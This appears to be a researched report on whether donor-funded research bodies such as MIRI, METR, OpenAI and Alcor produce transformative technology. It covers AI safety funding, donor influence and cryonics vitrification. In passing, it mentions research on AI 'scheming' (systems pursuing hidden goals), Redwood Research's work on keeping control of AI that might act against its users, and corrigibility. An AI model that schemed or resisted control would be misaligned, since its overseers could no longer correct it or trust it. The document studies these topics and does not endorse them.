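# Can philanthropically funded research organisations produce transformative technology, and how is their work judged?

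## What are these organisations, and what would count as success?

A research charity is a body that does research and lives mainly on gifts and grants from private donors. Some research charities are independent non-profits with their own offices. Others are institutes inside a university, where a donor rather than the university or the state pays most of the salaries. Non-profit laboratories in general lean much more on public money. American non-profits spent $31 billion on research and development (R&D) in the 2023 fiscal year, and 40% of it came from the federal government, according to NCSES's *U.S. Nonprofits Spent $31 Billion on R&D Activities in FY 2023*. (NCSES, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, is the statistical office of the US National Science Foundation.)

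Most research charities work on ordinary scientific problems. A few want to bring about a transformative technology, or to make one safe. A transformative technology is one that changes how a large part of society lives or produces goods and services, such as high-yield crops or general-purpose AI. Many charities with this ambition come from two connected movements, transhumanism and AI safety.

Transhumanism is the movement that wants technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a leading transhumanist, writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that the biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word, in 1957. Bostrom also traces the idea to the Enlightenment, when Condorcet wondered whether medicine could lengthen human life without any fixed limit. Artificial intelligence became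 part of this history early, when the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It overlaps with AI ethics, a larger field that deals mostly with bias, transparency and the power of those who run AI systems, but AI safety emphasises severe risks, including extinction. Its roots are partly transhumanist. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that two of the first organisations to study the risks of AI had close ties to that movement. People who expected machines to surpass humans were naturally among the first to ask how that could go badly.

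Seven bodies come up again and again in arguments about whether this kind of giving works:

- Alcor, which Fred and Linda Chamberlain founded in California in 1972, preserves legally dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. It lives partly on members' fees, so it fits the definition of a research charity only loosely.
- The Foresight Institute dates from 1986. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson set it up to prepare society for nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines with atomic precision.
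- The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded in 2000, first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and works on the dangers of such a system.
- The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford under Bostrom in 2005 (Campos and Schiff say 2003) to study threats to humanity's survival and other very long-range questions. It closed in 2024.
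- SENS Research Foundation, from 2009, set out to develop treatments that repair the bodily damage of ageing.
- OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, free of any need to earn a return.
- METR began in 2022 as a team inside another AI safety non-profit and became independent in 2023. It carries out model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do.

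### Three ways to produce something

A philanthropically funded research organisation can build a technology itself, as OpenAI set out to do. It can supply something others build on, such as a method, a dataset, a measuring tool, a concept or a trained researcher. It can also steer or restrain a technology that others build, for example by persuading a company to test a system before release. A common complaint is that these organisations produce papers and conferences instead of technology, and whether that is fair depends on which of these contributions count as producing technology.

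Whether MIRI succeeded depends on which meaning of success is used. It failed as a builder, because it never made the AGI it was founded to hasten. In 2005 it turned to the risks of AI after its staff concluded that a superintelligent system might do enormous harm. It did much better as a supplier of concepts. Campos and Schiff find that safety researchers still use terms that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute promoted, such as "alignment" (getting an AI system to pursue what people want) and "corrigibility" (a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off). They also report the criticism that the two institutes' ideas might not fit real systems, because only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Wide use of a term is decent evidence that researchers find it useful, but much weaker evidence that any AI system is safer.

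Steering is the hardest of the three to give credit for. If a safety organisation succeeds, the result may be a disaster that never happens, which nobody can observe directly. Campos and Schiff argue that some of the movement's concerns may only be confirmed in the future, so its members have little feedback to learn from in the meantime.

The test also has to suit the aim. METR does not try to build powerful AI models, so it should be judged on whether its measurements are sound and whether anybody acts on them. For Alcor, producing the technology itself matters more. Research on preserving tissue could be useful to other scientists, but a good paper would not be enough for a member who has paid in the hope of revival.

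### From money to impact

Donations pay for outputs, which are the things an organisation directly makes or does. An output may lead to an outcome, which is something other people do differently because of it. Impact is the change in the world that follows. The organisation can take credit only for the part of that change that would not have happened anyway, which is called its counterfactual impact.

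An episode in the history of DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought, illustrates all of these links. The money came from the investor Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor. The output was Yudkowsky's introduction of two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Thiel. The outcome was that Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which Campos and Schiff describe as the first AI company with the stated mission of developing AGI.

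The impact of the introduction is harder to judge. Hassabis and Legg might have found another backer a few months later, in which case it brought DeepMind's start forward by only those months, or they might have given up, in which case one conversation altered the course of the whole field. Thiel's investment is consistent with either. A larger impact is also not necessarily a better one. MIRI had by then spent years warning about AGI, and anyone who shares its fears could reasonably count help for an AGI company as a harm. Lists of publications also leave out introductions like this one, so a count of papers can understate what an organisation did as well as overstate it.

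For many projects, the public record covers early steps such as funding but not impact. For example, the businessman Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen started Fast Grants in March 2020 to pay for urgent Covid-19 research. The programme raised more than $50 million and spent it on over 260 projects, including a saliva test and trials of existing drugs, according to *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (Stiffman, 2023). We can learn little from the number of grants about what the projects found, or which of them would have gone ahead with other funding. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Stiffman that efforts to improve science have tended to have good ideas and good intentions "but without good evidence" that they worked.

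### Why private donors might be needed

The economic case for giving to research starts with a weakness of markets that the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow described around 1960. Knowledge is hard to keep to oneself. Suppose a discovery would cost $10 million to make and be worth $50 million to its users, but rivals would copy it so quickly that the firm that paid for it could earn only $5 million. The firm will not fund it, and society misses a net gain of $40 million. The problem is worst for basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular use in view. The Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research universities, uses this reasoning in *Federal Investment in Science* (2026), arguing that long-term, non-commercial science appeals less to businesses that need to be confident of recouping their investment.

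American spending fits the theory fairly well, though firms do more basic research than a simple version of it would predict. According to NCSES's *Indicators 2026* (2026), basic research made up 6% of business R&D in 2023, against 24% of federal R&D commitments in the 2024 fiscal year. But businesses spend so much on R&D that they still funded 34% of the country's basic research in 2024.

So far this is an argument for somebody other than a firm to pay, and governments already do, so the case for donors needs a further step. A public agency has to defend its choices, and it usually asks panels of established scientists to rank proposals. A proposal that several reviewers find odd will tend to lose to one that they all find sound, even if the odd one would matter more if it worked. Donors only have to convince themselves. The donors Stiffman describes similarly say that public grants are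 too restrictive and take too long to win, and that risky or speculative projects are underfunded. The history of AI safety offers some support for this. MIRI took up the subject years before it attracted wide public attention, and the early field depended on a small group of private donors.

Donors can also award money quickly. Fast Grants paid out its first round within 48 hours, while applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, typically wait hundreds of days. Speed is very valuable in a pandemic, but less obviously so for a twenty-year programme on ageing, where patience probably matters more.

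### Accountability and scale

Donors are free to back strange ideas, whether good or bad. Voters can't remove them, and they don't owe an explanation to the scientists they turn down. Some of the people Stiffman interviewed worry about a handful of technology billionaires steering science. David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University, told her that some scientists see the new funders as treating science as another institution to disrupt, like the music industry or taxicabs.

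*Mapping philanthropic support of science* (2024), a network analysis of funders and recipients, found that philanthropic funders tend to give locally and to keep supporting the same recipients. The paper infers that criteria beyond research excellence play an important part. This is some evidence that donors search less widely for neglected ideas than the argument for philanthropic funding supposes. Staying with a recipient can also be useful, because long research needs steady money, and some donors provide it on purpose. The Arc Institute, a biomedical non-profit that Collison helped to launch, funds its scientists for eight years at a time and lets them change direction.

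The other objection is that the sums are small. Stiffman, drawing on National Science Foundation surveys, reported that non-profit giving to basic research rose from $1.5 billion in 1990 to $9.8 billion in 2020. A later edition of the series, NCSES's *U.S. basic research expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*, revises the 2020 figure to $10.2 billion and estimates $12.1 billion for 2023. The rise looks more modest after accounting for inflation and the growth of other funding.

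| Year | Non-profit funding of US basic research | In 2017 dollars | Share of all US basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 6.5% |
| 2015 | $11.1 billion | $11.4 billion | 13.1% |
| 2016 | $8.3 billion | $8.5 billion | 9.5% |
| 2020 | $10.2 billion | $9.7 billion | 9.1% |
| 2023 (estimate) | $12.1 billion | $9.9 billion | 8.7% |

After inflation, the eightfold increase since 1990 is about fourfold, and there was hardly any growth between 2020 and 2023. The fall in 2016 is probably largely an artefact of a change in data sources. *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) explains that NCSES had a new survey of non-profits for that year, but estimated non-profits' own spending for 1998 to 2015 from a 1996–97 survey. The split between basic and other research is also modelled for non-federal funders, so the long trend is somewhat uncertain.

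A broader measure adds applied research and the income from endowments that past donors built up. On this measure, the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* estimates that philanthropy supplied $27.0 billion to American universities and non-profit research organisations in 2024, or 21% of their research funding. The federal government supplied $63.3 billion, about half. The Alliance put the philanthropic total for 2023 at $24.2 billion, including $7.4 billion in endowment income, according to Lowry (2025) in *Science Philanthropy*.

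These are rough numbers. Universities put a good deal of their own money into research, and an estimate of philanthropy depends on how much of that money one traces back to old gifts. Estimates from tax records leave out gifts from private individuals, and the researchers behind one such estimate told Physics World that their figure was probably too low.

No plausible correction to the $27.0 billion figure would make philanthropy a large part of US R&D spending. The United States spent an estimated $993 billion on R&D in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, so $27.0 billion is about 2.7% of the total. Even the Alliance, which exists to encourage giving to science, accepts that gifts cannot replace public funding. It recommends philanthropy for its flexibility, speed and tolerance of risk (Science Philanthropy Alliance, 2025).

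The mix of spending matters as much as the total. About two-thirds of American R&D is experimental development, which turns knowledge into new products and processes, and businesses carry out 91% of that. Non-profits concentrate on basic research, so philanthropic money is much better placed to supply parts of a technology than to build a finished one. The gap between business and philanthropic spending is especially wide in AI. NCSES estimates that American companies spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023, more than two and a half times what philanthropy gave that year to university and non-profit research in all fields combined. A charity needs far less money to test advanced AI, or to argue about how companies should use it, than to compete with those companies in building it.

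## How do wealthy donors shape what gets researched?

A few million dollars is a tiny share of national R&D spending, but it can be most of the money in a young field. AI safety was in that position for years, which makes it a useful case for seeing how donors influence research. Donors can redirect a field without telling scientists what to conclude. They decide whom to fund, and they set topics through calls for proposals and prizes. Researchers also guess what donors will like and plan around it. Organisations that live on grants need donors to renew them, and occasionally a donor stops paying without warning.

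### Who pays for AI safety

How much donors influence research depends largely on how many funders a researcher can turn to. A dataset on the history of AI safety, published by one person in 2026, gives a rough idea of that number for one field. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as foundings, publications, grants and closures, with a source for each. The 79 grants with a stated amount total about $764 million. The compiler kept donors' annual totals separate to avoid double counting, and left out pledges and venture capital.

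| Funder | Itemised grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $177 million | 23% |
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million | 21% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144 million | 19% |
| ARIA, a British research agency | $74 million | 10% |
| Future of Life Institute | $39 million | 5% |
| FTX Future Fund | $19 million | 2% |
| Other philanthropic funders | $37 million | 5% |
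| Other public bodies | $106 million | 14% |
| AI Safety Fund, run by an association of AI companies | $9 million | 1% |

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied 77% of the philanthropic money in this table. Open Philanthropy grew out of the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, use to give away their fortune. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

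The table understates Coefficient Giving's role. Campos and Schiff put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, an AI publication that Coefficient Giving mainly funds. Together, these grants total more than half a billion dollars, about three times what the dataset lists.

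The compiler's finding that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 looks doubtful. Over the whole period, the table shows $415 million from philanthropy and $339 million from governments, with most of the government money dating from 2023 or later. But Coefficient's $205 million, a further $46 million or so that it gave in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $101 million for 2023 to 2025 add up to about $352 million, which is more than the government total for all years.

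Some of the government figures are also announced budgets, not money already spent. One Canadian programme, for example, runs for five years. The categories don't match exactly, and a careful recount might still favour governments in a particular year. It is safer to conclude that governments went from providing almost nothing to being a major source of funds within about three years.

One person also decided what to include in the dataset, and searched 2024 and 2025 much more thoroughly than earlier years, so any rise in recorded events is partly due to the more thorough search. The dataset dates MIRI's founding to 2005, when the organisation turned to AI risk, whereas other accounts give 2000. Recipients appear only in free-text descriptions, so they are much harder to analyse than donors.

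### Choosing whom to fund

Donors may fund an organisation without sharing its views. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) to donors. He noted that its two best-known backers, Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with it about AI. The Institute believed that AGI would be catastrophic by default, and that safety depended on working out how to give it goals compatible with human ones. Thiel seemed to think that faster innovation in general was good, while Kurzweil seemed to see safety as a matter of transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky guessed that they gave because of the Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, or to raise interest in ambitious technology.

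His evidence was thin. He had watched both men speak at the summits and had found no public statement in which either agreed with the Institute's specific views. If he was right, though, a famous donor's gift is weak evidence that the donor finds the research convincing. The Institute also kept its own view of AGI, which counts against the idea that donors simply buy conclusions. Donors may still have affected how it spent its time, because an organisation whose backers like its conference has a good reason to keep holding conferences, whatever the staff consider most important.

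A few years later Karnofsky was choosing grantees as the head of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. Campos and Schiff describe him as part of a group that expected AI to improve gradually and thought the safety problem less intractable than MIRI did. That outlook favours experiments on existing systems and close contact with AI companies. Open Philanthropy then paid for courses, fellowships, conferences and new organisations, which spread its preferences to people who had never applied to it for a grant.

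The field did move in this direction. In the dataset, theory and broad strategy fall from 67% of events in 2005 to 2013 to 6% in 2024 to mid-2026, while technical safety work rises to about 60%. It's hard to say how much of this shift Open Philanthropy caused, partly because the early period contains only nine events. Large language models also gave researchers real systems to experiment on, which would have drawn many of them away from pure theory whoever the donor was. Open Philanthropy also supported MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, so it was funding the older school of thought too.

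### Setting topics, and guessing what donors want

Donors choose a research topic when they give to an organisation with a single purpose. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that the MIT professor Max Tegmark had co-founded to reduce the risks of advanced AI. His gift was more than eight times the roughly $1.2 million that Open Philanthropy, which later became the field's dominant funder, spent on technical AI safety that year.

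A call for proposals lets a funder steer research more precisely. The funder publishes a list of topics, and researchers with other ideas either rewrite them to fit or don't apply. Reviewers then choose among proposals that already match the funder's view of the field. In 2025, Open Philanthropy announced a $40 million call for proposals in technical AI safety. The AI Safety Fund directed $4 million in 2024 and another $5.2 million in 2025 to evaluations of what AI systems can do in biology, in cyberattacks and as autonomous agents.

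Unlike grants, prizes pay only for results. They can attract people with no credentials in the field, but mostly those who can afford to work without a grant.

Researchers sometimes show that a kind of work is possible before funders set aside large sums for it. The dataset contains no itemised grants for model evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million from then on, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Most of that money came from public bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union. The team that became METR had been running evaluations since 2022, presumably funded by more general grants.

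Researchers may avoid projects they expect a donor to dislike, but this is hard to document because a project that nobody proposes leaves no record. The clearest account comes from a former OpenAI employee, who told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," he said. A donor has less power over a grantee than an employer has over its staff, but an applicant who needs a grant has good reason to be similarly cautious.

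Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, is the best-known field in which critics suspect that donors have influenced what gets researched. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on language models, wrote in 2024 that some academics took up the subject because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

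Company research and training programmes seem more likely to have caused the surge in interpretability papers than researchers chasing grants. The grant dataset contains only about $1 million for interpretability, against 657 papers in 2025 alone. However, it leaves out AI companies' research budgets and lists training programmes under other categories. Those programmes bring many newcomers into the field and pair them with established mentors, so a funder can influence what people study without making any grants for that subject.

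### Renewal and sudden withdrawal

An organisation with a five-year grant can displease its donor in the second year with less risk to its funding. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy centre at Georgetown University. It funded Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might act against their users, in shorter instalments. Redwood received $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, but only $5.3 million in 2023.

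These figures show how exposed an organisation can be, since few other donors could have replaced sums of that size, but they don't show that Redwood changed its work to please anybody. Short grants are also useful because they let a donor stop paying for something that isn't working. A donor who commits for longer gives up some of that control in return for the grantee's independence.

A donor's collapse can end its research funding, as happened with the FTX Future Fund. The fund was the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which Sam Bankman-Fried ran. Between February and August 2022, it made $18.7 million in identifiable AI safety grants, and perhaps $32 million in total. FTX collapsed that November and the fund dissolved. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

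The collapse hurt charities that had counted on promised grants, and some that had already been paid faced clawbacks, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* A clawback is a demand to return money that a bankrupt company paid out before it failed, so that its creditors can share it. This can be worse for a charity than losing a future grant, because the charity may have already spent the money on salaries.

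Redwood had received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022, more than a third of the fund's identifiable AI safety grants. Its recorded grants from FTX and Open Philanthropy together fell from $17.3 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023. (Some of the 2022 money was probably for later years, so its spending need not have fallen as sharply.)

Losing the funder hurt particular organisations and their staff, but AI safety research as a whole kept growing. The dataset's compiler searched for phrases specific to AI safety and found 427 papers from 2022 and 890 from 2023. The count partly reflects how fashionable those phrases had become, but one would not expect it to double if the field had lost an essential funder.

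### The charge of insularity

Money and ideas in AI safety pass through many of the same people, and several critics think this weakens the research. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors make the sociological version of this argument, describing AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four activities that sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

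Each activity brings people to the others. A student might start on the community's forums, join a university group, read the community's books, follow its career advice, take a job at an AI company, and then return to the forums to read safety papers. Donors pay for several of these steps. Ahmed and her co-authors say the Future Fund's grants enlarged the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI.

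Most young research fields would look something like this. The analysis gives a reason to discount agreement within the community, but it does not show that the community's claims about AI are false. When people come to a belief through the same courses and forums, with money from the same donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many people who reached the belief separately.

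Transformer reports that effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, is a small part of global health philanthropy but dominates AI safety. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations with ties to the movement. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, once worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such connections in good faith, but the article argues that the connections at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

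Publishing habits add to the problem, because many safety researchers post their work on forums or preprint servers and skip peer review. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked non-academic researchers why, some told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Speed is a better reason, as Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in this field. But readers who already share an author's worries are less likely to notice when the author overstates them.

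One group of researchers has compared recent studies of "scheming" (AI systems that pursue hidden goals) with the ape language research of about fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language saw it too readily. The group wants more rigorous experiments because it takes the risk from scheming seriously.

Transformer published all this while getting most of its money from Coefficient Giving. So the funding did not prevent the outlet from criticising the community Coefficient funds, although outsiders cannot know which stories it decided not to pursue.

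In *Effective Altruism* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She says transhumanists learned in the early 2000s to present their programme as a matter of safety and human welfare. She cites a 2002 strategy document by the transhumanist James Hughes, who advised the movement to stress safety and fair access to win political support. She also claims that the resulting agenda reflects the financial interests of its main funders, technology billionaires with investments in AI, biotechnology and cryptocurrency.

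The texts she quotes are good evidence of a continuity of ideas. Nick Bostrom, for example, warned about superintelligent AI and also said it would be a tragedy if nobody ever built it. Her claim about financial interests is harder to establish. Someone who expects AI to transform the world has reason both to invest in it and to worry about it, so owning many AI shares is consistent with sincere concern as well as self-interest. Open Philanthropy also helped to sustain MIRI, an odd choice for a donor trying to protect AI investments, since MIRI's founder now wants a halt to advanced AI development.

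### What defenders say

The best defence of the donors is that for a long time almost nobody else would pay for work on AI alignment. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics regarded it as "very fringe", and Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. American federal agencies have shown little interest in the subject. A student who wanted to work on it in 2010 had few places to apply, and there was no university degree that a cautious funder could use to judge whom to trust, so donors could hardly avoid giving money to people they already knew. That defence is weaker now that the subject attracts more applicants than its training programmes can take.

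Defenders can also point out that interest in the field has grown faster than funding from its largest donor. The number of safety papers in the dataset rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Open Philanthropy spent about $82 million on technical safety in 2021 and between $28 million and $50 million in 2024, depending on how one counts. Donors may still strongly influence which non-profits exist, but they can hardly be paying for most of this research.

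Other sources of money also distort research. The former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company had a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Companies can also withdraw support suddenly. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling systems much more capable than people and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years, but disbanded it in May 2024. Universities reward work that their journals and hiring committees recognise, and those committees mostly ignored AI safety for its first fifteen years.

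No funder is neutral, so it is better for researchers to have several possible funders than to rely on one. A researcher who could work for a company, a university or a donor can risk disappointing any one of them, because the other two remain options. The growth of government money is good news for this reason, even if it never overtook philanthropy.

### The money from AI companies' shareholders

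Philanthropy may be about to grow much faster than government funding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares.

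Shareholders in OpenAI and other companies may add to this funding. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the valuations of leading American AI firms could increase the amount donors intend to give by at least $37 billion a year.

Not all of this money will arrive, and much of it will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price could fall before then. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes. But AI safety is still a small field, and one per cent of the founders' pledge would exceed all the itemised grants in the dataset combined.

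Some of the likely recipients exist to check on Anthropic, which creates a difficulty. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. The new version recommends that large AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works at the company and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, led the revision. Transformer reports that he has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

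A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could still depend financially on people who do. If half of its budget came from Anthropic staff, a report that led a regulator to delay one of the company's models might lower the share price and so reduce the value of next year's donations. The reviewer's staff could see this without anyone threatening them. The same problem arises when a drug company funds the institute that tests its drugs, even if the drugs are good and the scientists are honest.

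Donors could also skew research through their choice of organisations. Groups that help AI companies reduce risk without slowing down would be natural recipients, while groups that want AI development to stop would probably get little. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Elmore has a stake in the dispute, and funders turn down organisations for many reasons. However, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, but as long as the non-profit keeps the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on Anthropic's value.

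Replacing one large donor with many new ones would give the field many more sources of money, but hardly any more independent opinions about what to research if most of the new donors rely on the same few advisers. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says he does not expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role in the coming growth. But newly rich engineers have little time to study grant applications. Coefficient now offers funds that other donors can join, and Longview Philanthropy and a few similar organisations advise on large gifts to AI safety.

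## What have transhumanist organisations built?

Transhumanists funded their own research long before AI safety had any large donors. Three of their programmes aimed to develop a physical technology: cryonics, molecular nanotechnology and life extension. All three have run for more than twenty years, so we can compare their results with their promises.

### Cryonics

Cryonics, the cold storage of the dead for later revival, has never been popular. Companies such as Alcor had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s, according to Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. (Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had earlier run MIRI.)

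The main obstacle is ice, because its growing crystals damage the tissue's cells and blood vessels. Vitrification cools tissue without forming ice. A machine pumps antifreeze chemicals called cryoprotectants through the blood vessels, and they replace much of the water in the tissue. As the temperature falls, the mixture thickens instead of crystallising, and at around −125°C it becomes a glass, in effect a liquid too stiff to flow. Chemical change almost stops at that point, so in theory the tissue will keep for centuries.

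Recovering the tissue undamaged is harder. Cryoprotectant poisons cells at high concentrations, but too little lets ice form. Ice also forms more easily during warming than during cooling. *Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reports that with one mixture, called VMP, researchers can cool a kidney at just 2°C a minute but have to warm it at about 50°C a minute. Heat from outside takes too long to reach the middle of a large organ, and uneven warming cracks the vitrified tissue.

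The idea of using vitrification for whole organs came from conventional medical research. The cryobiologist Gregory Fahy proposed it in the early 1980s while at the American Red Cross, and *Vitrification as an Approach to Cryopreservation* (Fahy, MacFarlane and colleagues, 1984) set out the principles. Cryonics supporters later helped pay for its slow development. Two of them, Saul Kent and Bill Faloon, sold vitamins by mail order under the name Life Extension Foundation. They put more than $200,000 of the profits into the company Cryovita, according to Biostasis, a website run by cryonics advocates.

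Their larger commitment was to 21st Century Medicine, a Californian company that Fahy later joined. Life Extension Magazine's *The Foundations Life Extension Research Budget* reports that the foundation and some of its members gave the company more than $1 million between 1993 and January 1997. The expenses covered by the $68,000 for that January included a tissue chopper, rat cages, a second-hand truck and an overdue bill. Kent says in *Life Extension’s Visionary Plan to Conquer Aging and Death* that by 2005 the foundation was spending over $6 million a year on research of all kinds.

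These are the donor's own figures, from a magazine that promotes its supplements. According to 21st Century Medicine's *Expanding the Boundaries of Preservation Science*, the company also received some public money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for its work on storing kidneys and hearts for a few days.

The best-known result is a single rabbit kidney that kept its owner alive after being vitrified, reported in *Physical and biological aspects of renal vitrification* (Fahy, Wowk and colleagues, 2009). In December 2002, the researchers removed the kidney and filled it with M22, the company's strongest cryoprotectant mixture, at twice their usual pressure. They cooled it to about −130°C, kept all of it below the glass transition temperature for about eight minutes, warmed it, and put it back into the same rabbit. They then removed the other kidney. The rabbit lived on the vitrified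 kidney for 48 days, until the researchers killed it to examine the organ. A second rabbit lived for only nine days.

Kent told his readers that the kidney had supported life "in a normal fashion", but the scientific paper reported that creatinine, a waste product that kidneys remove from the blood, settled well above a healthy rabbit's level. The animal lost 18% of its weight in five days and did not regain it, and parts of the kidney were dead. Fahy and his colleagues called the result anecdotal, but it showed that a large organ could recover from the glassy state and keep an animal alive.

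A group at the University of Minnesota achieved reliable recovery two decades later. Its method, nanowarming, fills the organ's blood vessels with iron oxide particles and heats them with an alternating magnetic field, warming the whole organ from within. Fahy and his colleague Brian Wowk co-authored an early kidney study, *Vitrification and Nanowarming of Kidneys* (Sharma, Rao and colleagues, 2021). Two years later, Han and colleagues stored rat kidneys for up to 100 days and transplanted them into five rats with no other kidney. All five survived the 30-day study, and their creatinine was normal by day 23. Hosgood and Nicholson (2023), transplant researchers at Cambridge, called this "a significant step forward" in *Vitrification and Nanowarming. Is this the Future of Kidney Transplantation*.

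Human organs are much larger. Gangwar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Physical vitrification and nanowarming at liter-scale CPA volumes*, cooled bags of cryoprotectant holding up to three litres. The centre of the largest bag cooled at about 0.5°C a minute, which was fast enough for M22, which needs about 0.1°C a minute, but much too slow for an older mixture that needs 2.5°C a minute. They successfully rewarmed two litres of M22. They also vitrified pig livers with a different mixture, but did not rewarm them. *In vivo toxicity assessment of silica-coated iron oxide nanoparticles for nanowarming*, published in May 2026, still lists several problems to solve before hospitals could use the method.

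Cryonics money contributed to a technology that may one day change transplantation. The Minnesota rat kidneys contained VMP, which Fahy's team had also used in the 2002 experiment, and M22 was the only mixture that worked at three litres. The donors' effect is less certain. Kent claimed in 2005 that no other laboratory was trying to vitrify large pieces of tissue. If he was roughly right, the work might have stopped for years without his foundation. But Minnesota invented nanowarming, and the prospect of storing organs for transplant would probably have attracted someone else eventually.

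### Preserving a brain, and reviving a person

In 2010 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a small non-profit, offered a prize for preserving a whole brain so well that every connection between its neurons could be traced under an electron microscope. A kidney can still filter blood after losing some of its tissue, but a brain that lost the same share might lose the memories and personality that cryonics exists to save. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf pledged $100,000 to fund the prize. The foundation's *Prize Overview* divides the contest into a first stage for a small mammal and a second for a large one.

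No cryonics organisation entered. In *Verifiable brain preservation*, a talk transcribed by diyhpl.us, the foundation's president, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, recalls that 21st Century Medicine tried what was probably the best vitrification method available to cryonics companies. It prevented ice but shrank the brain too much to meet the criteria. Hayworth pointed out that shrinkage is not necessarily damage, but the usual cryonics method still failed the one independent test designed for it.

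Robert McIntyre and Fahy won with a different method. They pumped in glutaraldehyde, a fixative that locks proteins in place within moments, before adding cryoprotectant and cooling the brain. This won the first stage with a rabbit brain in 2016 and the second, worth $80,000, with a pig brain in 2018. The fixative is lethal. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* calls the product "a very, very dead brain" and rules out biological revival. The only remaining hope would be to scan the brain and run a copy of the mind on a computer, which nobody knows how to do. In an interview quoted in the foundation's *BPF in the News*, Hayworth called preservation "not that difficult" and revival "insanely" difficult.

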